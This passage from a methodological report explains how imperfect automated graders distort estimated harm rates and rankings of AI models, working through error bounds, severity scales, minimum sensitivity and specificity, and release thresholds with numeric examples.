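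The same formula also bounds the gap between two models' harm rates. If the models' flagged rates are 8% and 12%, their harm rates differ by 4/J percentage points. J is at most 1, so the gap is at least 4 points. If sensitivity is at least 70% and specificity at least 95%, J is at least 0.65 and the gap is at most 6.2 points.

The ranking can still be recovered if graders treat their own responses differently. Vossler and colleagues prove that two graders and four targets are enough for this, provided that each grader is better than chance and equally accurate on all targets other than itself. If the two graders are also two of the targets, each grades the other and both remaining models. If those remaining models have different harm rates, they provide two reference points for converting one grader's flagged rates to the other's scale, so all four models can be compared.

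With three or more levels of severity, the ranking may be impossible to recover even if the grader is equally accurate on every target. Here is an invented example on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Mean, if all scores are right | Mean, if the grader scores half of the true 2s as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 55% | 25% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Model Y | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

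Model Y is more harmful if the scores are right, but model X is more harmful if the grader underrates the worst responses. The scores are consistent with both possibilities.

The assumption that a grader is equally accurate on all targets is the weak point, as the previous example of a target with shared blind spots showed. It can fail even without shared blind spots, if one model's harmful responses are blatant and another's are subtle. Vossler and colleagues therefore tested how rankings changed as they let a grader's accuracy vary increasingly between targets. On three of five benchmarks, the correlation between the new and original rankings stayed above 0.95. It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro.

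The gap between models seems to have mattered more than the number of levels. Rankings held up on MTBench, a multi-level benchmark where the models fell into clear tiers, but not on MMLU-Pro, where answers are simply right or wrong. None of the five benchmarks tested safety. Well-trained models whose harm rates differ by a percentage point or two would probably be hard to rank this way.

Allowing for uncertainty about the graders also made the estimated ranges for models' ranks more reliable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 95% ranges from Vossler and colleagues contained the true rank for 89% of models, compared with 56% for ranges that allowed only for the limited number of questions.

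### Where minimum values can come from

The most direct way to set the minimums is to use lower confidence limits from a labelled sample instead of best estimates. Chen and colleagues recommend using different responses to set the minimums and to measure the flagged rate, and widening the limits when several must hold at once. Shen and colleagues' 75% ranges are meant to steady an estimate, and they miss the true error rate too often to guarantee a minimum.

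In the running example, the grader caught 16 of 20 harmful responses and passed 456 of 480 safe ones. The lower limits are about 56% for sensitivity and 93% for specificity, which give a harm rate between roughly 0.7% and 14%. But those 500 labels are a random sample of the evaluation, and the estimate from them alone is 4%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. So when people can label a random sample of the evaluation, it is better to estimate the harm rate directly from those labels. The lower limits are useful when the labels come from somewhere else.

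In those cases, the grader's worst result in earlier audits is a better starting point than its average for setting a minimum sensitivity. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of harmful responses in one audit, 88% in another and 64% when the responses were rewritten as stories, so 97% would be hard to defend as a minimum. Even 64% is only the worst result found so far, and the grader could do worse on a new target. Planted responses are a poor basis for the minimum because graders may catch planted harm more easily than natural harm.

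A range can still be more robust than a corrected estimate. In the example from the section on shared mistakes, the target's harm rate was 10%, its flagged rate was 9.5%, and the grader's sensitivity had fallen to 50%. The usual correction gave 6%. Assuming a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 95% gives a range of 4.7% to 13.6%, which contains the true rate even though the sensitivity assumption is false. The upper limit is calculated as if every flag were correct, which in this case more than offset the error in assumed sensitivity. If the grader had made no wrong flags, the flagged rate would have been 5%, and the upper limit of 7.1% would have been below the true rate.

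### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Knowing only that the harm rate is between 3.2% and 11.4% can be enough for a developer to make a release decision, depending on the limit. The model meets a limit of 15% and fails a limit of 3%. The range is inconclusive only if the limit falls inside it.

One can also calculate how low the grader's sensitivity would have to be to change the decision, which avoids having to choose a minimum sensitivity. If the grader flags 8% of responses, the harm rate can exceed 20% only when the grader catches less than 40% of harmful responses. People who disagree about whether its sensitivity is 60% or 90% can still agree that the harm rate is below 20%.

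The objection is stronger when the limit is strict. Suppose the limit is 5% and we know only that the grader's sensitivity is at least 70%. We can then be sure that a model meets the limit only if its flagged rate is below 0.70 × 5% = 3.5%. But the grader in the running example wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, so even a model that never gave a harmful response would fail. If we also know that the grader's specificity is at most 97%, the cutoff rises to 6.35%, and a model could pass with a harm rate of up to about 1.8%. If we knew both error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 8.75%, as in the test by Feng and colleagues. Accounting for sampling error would lower all of these cutoffs.

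Ranges can also show which model has the higher harm rate in some comparisons, even if the grader is more accurate on one model than on another. If the grader's sensitivity is at least 70% and its specificity at least 95% on each model, a model with a flagged rate of 2% has a harm rate of at most 2.9%, and a model with a flagged rate of 20% has a harm rate of at least 15.8%. When ranges overlap, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting every rank that a model could have. In their 1,000 simulations, the reported ranks always included the true ones, while ordering the models by the midpoints of their ranges never gave the correct order.
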